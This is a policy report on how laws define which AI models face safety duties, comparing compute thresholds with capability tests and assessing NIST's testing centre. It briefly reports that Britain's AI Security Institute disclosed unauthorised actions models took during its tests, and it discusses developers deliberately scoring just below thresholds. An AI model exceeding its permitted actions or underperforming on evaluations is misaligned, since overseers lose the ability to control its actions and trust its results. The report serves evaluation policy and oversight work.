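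Unnecessary duties do less harm if a regulator can lift them later. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary safeguards on this condition. Failing to identify a dangerous model is especially harmful if its developer publishes the parameters, because nobody can recall them.

For catastrophic risks, missing a dangerous model is usually the worse mistake, so the line should be somewhat below the point where danger begins. Tests also tend to understate ability, and models improve after testing. Heim and Koessler suggest that a compute threshold could include a roughly tenfold safety margin for future post-training improvements. For the simulated attack, a regulator could require more testing at a 20% success rate and stronger safeguards at 50%.

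The margin can't be too wide, because a regulator has limited staff. Suppose 100 models take the test, and the true success rate is 60% for five of them and 40% for the other 95. If each model makes 200 attempts, the first rule would cover all five of the stronger models and about 17 of the weaker ones. The regulator would then spend most of its time on models whose true success rate is below the line.

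### Compute first, tests later

In Heim and Koessler's two-stage design, compute determines who must test, and the test results determine which safeguards apply. Spending could replace compute in the first stage. The table shows the development stages that Erben and colleagues describe and one way to assign the duties.

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|---|
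| Planning the hardware | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate size of the model and the most computing it could use | None, because too much may change |
| Experiments with small models | 2 to 6 weeks before training | A better estimate of compute, and early results | Forecast the test scores |
| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before training | The final plan | Notify the regulator and protect the model against theft |
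| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | The actual compute, and a model to test | Run the tests |
| Before release | After testing | The test scores | Adopt the safeguards that the scores require |

The tests can't catch a dangerous model that the compute filter misses. If the filter catches 90% of dangerous models and the tests catch 80% of those, the law catches only 72%. The compute threshold should therefore be low, which is affordable if the first tests are cheap. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark may be too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. At those limits, running six benchmarks on a model would cost $6,000 and take one person 18 working days. Testing 100 models would cost $600,000 and take 1,800 working days, or about a year's work for eight people.

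Even a low general filter can miss specialised models. ESM3, a biology model, was trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate ESM3 because it could help with some of the steps towards a biological weapon. The revoked American executive order had a lower threshold for biological models, which would have caught a model of this size. However, Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good guide for highly specialised biological tools. These tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers.

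### Forecasting a score from smaller models

A developer can forecast a large model's score by training small models with the same methods, testing them and extending the trend. Suppose models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations succeed at 2%, 5% and 12% of tasks. The log-odds of success rise by about 0.95 with each tenfold increase in compute. If this continues, a model trained with 10^26 operations will succeed at about 48%. But if the trend beyond 10^24 is a fifth flatter or steeper, the result will be 38% or 57%, so the developer can't tell from the forecast whether the model will cross a 50% line.

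If every small model fails a long attack, a forecast can only extend the trend in how much of the attack each model completed. A forecast based on pre-training also leaves out the effect of later reasoning training. Testing the partly trained model or its predecessor gives more relevant evidence, but neither model includes everything the developer will add before release.

Forecasts are therefore better for preparation than for final decisions. If a forecast puts a model near the line, the regulator could require stronger security during training and an early booking with the evaluators. Erben and colleagues also mention a proposal that developers predict their final test results from early ones. A developer whose predictions are badly wrong probably doesn't understand how its model will behave, and the regulator could respond with closer supervision.

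### Scores just below the line

Developers have more reason to aim for a low score if one more point can trigger expensive duties. Running the tests in sequence makes this easier, because a low score on the first test ends the process.

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that developers' reputations provide some protection, since customers may take a low benchmark score as a sign of a poor product. That is plausible for mathematics and programming but much less so for weapons, where a low score may even help sales. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also ban training on the test questions to raise or lower the result. If the regulator gets a substantially better score with the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's score should count.

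The law can also reduce the incentive to score low by increasing duties in several small steps, so that a developer gains less by staying below any one of them. A regulator could retest every model within, say, ten points of a line, and a few others chosen at random. An unusual number of scores just below the line would be a warning sign, but it would rarely prove anything with only about 15 frontier models a year.

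### Who may change the line

A threshold set in statute is predictable, but legislators may take years to change it. An official can change it faster, within the powers the law provides. The three main examples differ considerably.

| | FRONTIER Act (a bill) | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the line | An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The European Commission | The state legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
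| Direction | Up only | Up or down | Up or down |
| Timing | Review at least every two years | When necessary | Review every year, starting by 1 January 2027 |
| Adding a capability test | Needs a new law | Possible without a new law | Needs a new law |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary raise the figures for compute, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would have to publish the conclusion of each review, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The update clause would not let the Under Secretary lower a figure or substitute another measure.

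This restriction conflicts with the same clause's purpose. The official must choose thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, and must take better algorithms into account. Better algorithms let developers reach dangerous abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Yet if a review found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the official could only ask Congress to act. The restriction protects small companies from a sudden extension of the law, but letting the official lower the thresholds with long notice would also give them time to prepare.

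The AI Act is more flexible. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art" and supplement the benchmarks and indicators. The European Parliament or the member states can block these acts. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler object that cheaper hardware makes a model with a given operation count affordable to more developers but not more dangerous. They also criticise the article for omitting two better reasons: new knowledge about which models are risky, and changes in society's ability to cope with them.

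The Commission may not use this power soon. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 it had not committed to a new compute threshold, and the internal note that LexisNexis summarises postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition of "covered model" each year by regulation.

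Under SB 53, the department should also look for a definition that is simple to apply, that outsiders can check, and that, if possible, lets developers know before training whether the law will cover them. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. These instructions favour compute or spending over a test score, at least for deciding who must report. They would be less of an obstacle to using a later test to decide which safeguards a model needs.

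The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the register entry for these reviews, listed no report as filed. A separate panel advised Governor Newsom on AI safety in November. The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* include independent audits and emergency shutdowns but no change to these definitions.

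## What NIST could recommend, and whether it is able to

NIST cannot itself change the compute thresholds under these laws. It could still influence the officials who can, because a legislator who wants a different measure needs someone to design it and show that it works. NIST probably has enough legal authority to do that work. Its testing unit is the bigger problem, because it is small and, according to press reports, can no longer decide for itself what to publish.

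### What the law lets NIST do

NIST's work on AI covers research, testing, guidelines and standards, and advice on good practice, according to its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026). NIST can publish voluntary guidance, run evaluations, maintain test data and support standards bodies, where companies and outside experts agree on technical rules. It can't make a developer submit a model, fine one that refuses, or decide which models a law covers.

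The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to support measurement research and the development of voluntary standards. No current American law appears to direct NIST to propose a replacement for compute thresholds. NIST probably doesn't need such an order, since a recommended measure would be further voluntary guidance. But without an order, it has no deadline and no money set aside for the work, and a new director could drop it.

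Guidance becomes binding when a law refers to it. For example, a state law could apply to every model that scores above a certain level on a NIST test. A weaker reference can matter too. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish how they build national standards into their safety plans, so readers could see if a developer had ignored NIST's test.

CAISI has a weaker legal basis than NIST itself. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that the Commerce Secretary created it in its present form and that the June draft would write it into law. Until Congress does that, a later secretary could probably close or move it. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported in June 2025 that the renamed centre would keep writing guidance, developing voluntary standards, making voluntary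 agreements with companies and evaluating models.

### What Congress has proposed

The June draft comes closest to ordering the work that a replacement would need. It would have the centre catalogue the metrics and evaluation methods that industry and academia use, and test their efficacy. The draft doesn't define efficacy, so the centre might only have to check that a test gives stable scores, or it might have to find out whether the scores predict anything outside the test, which matters more to a legislator. The draft keeps 10^26 operations as the definition of a frontier model and wouldn't have the centre suggest another.

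The centre would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Its current budget is $10 million, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. It could also charge fees to large developers and their auditors, and pay technical experts as much as the US vice president earns.

But the section that creates the centre would expire three years after the law took effect. The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to set up the centre and another three months to appoint a director, so the work might not begin for five months. The remaining two and a half years might be enough to test today's metrics once. By then many of them would be saturated, and nobody would be required to test the metrics that replaced them.

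The confidentiality clause is a more serious obstacle to a legal threshold. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the centre may publish information from a developer only with the developer's consent, and no government may use that information to regulate the activity it concerns. This would encourage companies to be open with the centre. But if a company shared an unreleased model and the centre found that it scored above the legal threshold, the company could argue that the score came from information it had shared, so no regulator could act on it. A law that relied on the centre's tests would need an exception for official scores.

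The draft would also make the centre more like a regulator. The centre would license the private organisations that audit large developers, and refer problems in their reports to the Attorney General. Developers who cooperate with the centre now, when it can't punish them, might become more careful about what they share.

NIST would have to run at least one prize competition for reproducible benchmarks of how well AI can automate or assist with jobs. It could also award grants for designing and validating these benchmarks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The benchmarks would help with employment policy but, like GDPval, would be a poor way to identify dangerous models.

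The other proposals have less to do with a general measure. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the centre evaluate and improve protection against tampering, data leaks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It would also create a formal process for voluntary agreements with developers.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would give federal evaluators a better view of how well models can do AI research on their own, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported at the end of August. NIST would first have to define this ability, because companies use their own definitions in the figures they publish. Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act could supply some of the data, because it would add disclosure and audit requirements for this kind of research, according to Lau and colleagues.

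In February 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a broader bill, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026). It went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Bills that provide for changing the legal definition give that job to someone other than NIST. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a replacement for the threshold of 10^26 operations, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act gives its limited power over the thresholds to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who is not the under secretary who directs NIST. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model in an emergency, according to a summary from the Office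 of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July, and as of early September the bill's record showed no further action.

Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Obernolte still hopes the House will pass the summer's AI bill, which includes $100 million a year for the centre, before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The Senate would also have to pass it before then. Democrats will control both chambers from January.

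### What NIST could recommend

The easiest recommendation would be a shared vocabulary and a standard form for reporting results. The June draft already includes a pilot programme in which NIST would design a template for documenting models, with details such as the developer, release date and training data cutoff. NIST could add fields for the exact model version tested, the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. It could also ask for both compute estimates that Erben and colleagues propose.

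A few people could write this form and revise it after public comments. The main risk is that developers fill in only the flattering parts. NIST can't force them to fill in the rest, but it could ask them to explain each blank field, so that a regulator knows which ones to look into.

A standard test procedure would be more useful and take more work. NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2, leaves most settings to the evaluator, so NIST would have to choose them for each official test. It could then ask several laboratories to test the same model and compare their results to see whether they agree. The table shows invented scores for five laboratories that each give a model the same 200 questions five times.

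| | A | B | C | D | E | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the procedure | 62% | 66% | 70% | 71% | 76% | 5.3 points |
| Revised version | 68% | 69% | 70% | 70% | 71% | 1.1 points |

If chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, a larger spread in the laboratories' results would mean that the first version leaves too much to them. NIST would compare their logs, find the settings that differed and specify those settings in the revised version. The remaining differences would then be no larger than chance would explain.

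The procedure should also cover how a model reaches its answer. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for a task like booking a flight.

NIST already accredits laboratories in other fields and could accredit those that follow the procedure correctly. Private auditors could also use the procedure. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Without a common procedure, each auditor may test something different. But a bad official procedure could do more harm than none, because every laboratory would repeat the same mistake. NIST would also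 have to keep revising the token budget, because one that seems generous in 2026 might be far too small two years later.

NIST could go further and run held-out test sets itself. It plans to do something like this in its AI Technology Evaluation, the automated testing programme that dates from July 2026. Running such tests requires secure computers, experts to write and check questions, and a plan for replacing questions that leak or become too easy. Suppose NIST kept 900 secret questions and replaced 300 of them each year. It could publish the retired questions, so that outsiders could eventually check every question for errors, and use the 600 that remained to compare the old test with the new one.

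The weak point is access to closed models. A developer can record any test questions sent to its computers, and few developers will want to hand over a model's parameters instead. A fully automated programme could also miss abilities that a machine can't grade, such as designing an experiment or judging whether a plan will work.

A common scale would let NIST replace tests and still compare results with earlier years. CAISI has already built such scales to compare Chinese models with American ones. For legal use, NIST would also have to publish the calculation and freeze each version, so that a model's official score doesn't change when someone else releases a new model.

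Old open-weight models could help keep the scale stable, because NIST can store them and their parameters never change. They would work like the reference materials NIST supplies to other laboratories, which are samples with known properties for checking equipment. Suppose NIST had established that one stored model scores 62% on a test, give or take two points. A laboratory that got 54% would know, before it tested a new model, that something was wrong with its setup.

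These reference models would become too weak to check the hardest tests, so NIST would have to add stronger ones regularly. It can't store the best closed models unless their developers agree, and without them the scale would be least certain for the most capable models. A single scale also gives little warning of a model that is dangerous in only one field, and a note explaining this limitation is easy to overlook next to an official number.

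Most ambitiously, NIST could recommend one measure for one legal purpose and advise legislators on where to set the threshold. It would have to show, on new models, that the measure predicts something important better than compute does. Even then, the choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which is a political question. NIST could avoid answering it by describing the effects of several thresholds. The table does this for an invented cyber index and 40 models, six of which can take over a simulated company network.

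| Line on the index | Models covered | Covered, but can't complete the attack | Not covered, but can complete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| 60 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 70 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Legislators who considered a missed model much worse than an unnecessary test would choose 50. They would still need to know how uncertain the figures are, because with only six capable models, one surprising result could change the best choice. Once money depended on the threshold, developers would lobby NIST over the choice of tests and train their models with the official index in mind.

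NIST could instead conclude that no other measure works before training and recommend keeping compute as a first filter. It could still improve the filter with a standard for which operations count, including how to treat restarted training runs, text written by other models, and the training of a teacher model. This would need little money and no access to models. But a sound counting method doesn't justify any particular threshold, and people might take NIST's support for the method as support for 10^26. The filter would also keep missing small but capable models unless a law provided another way to find them.

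### Experience, money and leadership

NIST's centre has tested more models than its few public reports cover. Its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, made under President Biden, let it test their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. In May 2026 it announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

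This is good evidence that the centre can run tests and that companies will cooperate while the results have no legal consequences. It is weaker evidence that the centre could run an official measure, which would have to cover every important model and withstand challenges from developers that dislike their scores.

The centre's yearly budget of $10 million would pay for only limited testing and staff. At the price assumed earlier, 200 attempts at one simulated cyberattack cost about $100,000 per model. Running that single test on 15 frontier models would cost $1.5 million, or 15% of the budget, and would cover only one danger. If the centre spent its whole budget on specialists who cost $300,000 a year each, including overheads, it could employ 33 people and would have nothing left for computing or for writing questions.

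The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026, the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November.

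Three people therefore led the centre within about four months. The centre can finish a single evaluation despite such turnover, but a measure for legal use takes years of consistent work, because someone has to maintain the reference models, replace the questions and keep comparing predictions with results.

### Moving closer to the White House

In April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. On 12 October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

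The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the administration had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who did not want to be named. Neither account confirms that anyone had formally changed jobs.

Closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence, but there is little sign of either so far. The section on threats from AI in a June national security memo named security officials but not CAISI. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* names four people on the president's Super Intelligence Force, none of whom works for NIST or the Commerce Department.

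### The halt in publications

The halt in publications began well before the November report. In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the agencies carried out the president's executive order, Hindustan Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter. The White House also had CAISI take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to evaluate models for the government.

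The halt was partial, since CAISI still published its assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as no longer publishing its research. The halt may have applied mainly to American models at first or become stricter after the summer. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

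The original reason for the halt has also weakened. The agencies reportedly finished the order's testing framework at the start of August, but the centre was still silent three months later. Nothing since then points to a change. On 3 December, when the administration met the companies behind the September accord, the White House announced dates for audits and internal controls, but CNA's report of the meeting mentions no role for the centre.

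If NIST can't publish scores for American models, outsiders can't check whether its measure works. A regulator that used the measure would have to trust the agency, and the states and foreign governments that might otherwise adopt it would have little reason to.

### Whether a public body should do the measuring

The main argument for a public body is that private evaluators depend on the companies they test. An AI company can limit what its evaluators see or stop working with them. A government laboratory doesn't need the company's business and can give every model the same test.

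The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. But the highway safety agency, unlike NIST, can make rules. It can also test the same car a customer buys, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it or cut off access.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That helps the centre's case in Washington, but it is not strong evidence that the centre is independent, because a company may prefer voluntary testing to regulation.

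One objection is that a government agency is too slow. NIST had probably not finished its draft guide six months after releasing it for comment. The centre tests models much faster, and assessed GLM-5.2 about a month after its release. NIST could therefore use public comment to settle the general procedure, and let its technical staff replace questions under rules it had set in advance.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues for leaving such work to nonpartisan experts, and other critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. The June draft would do little about this. It would let the centre's director send assessments directly to the National Security Council, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term.

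Congress could set a fixed term and require the centre to publish every official score within, say, 60 days, leaving out only the secret tasks. An official would then have to break the law to hide a result. Close ties to the White House may be an advantage for a classified cyber test that the president's advisers use, but they are mostly a handicap for a public measure.

NIST also depends on developers' cooperation. It has done more than 40 evaluations, but developers might stop cooperating if a high score triggered expensive duties. A law could solve this by imposing the same duties on any developer that refuses to be tested. Without such a rule, NIST's records would be most complete for open models, many of them Chinese, and least complete for the American models that federal and state laws mainly address.

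Secrecy is a separate problem, because the government can keep the tasks secret and still publish the method and the scores. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter and so leaves decisions of great public importance unexplained. His concern applies even to a measure with accurate scores.

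Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. It publishes results on American models and has disclosed the unauthorised actions that models took during its own tests. But like the American agency, it can't force developers to cooperate. The EU's AI Office has more legal power because it is part of the European Commission, which can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine the provider under the AI Act. So far, though, the EU has mostly relied on outside experts to design a capability measure, and it hasn't adopted one.

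NIST could make up for some of its weaknesses by working with the British institute, as it did on Kimi K3. The two could share the cost of writing questions and test the same models with the same procedure. If their agreement let either publish the results, one government would find it harder to keep an unwelcome score secret.
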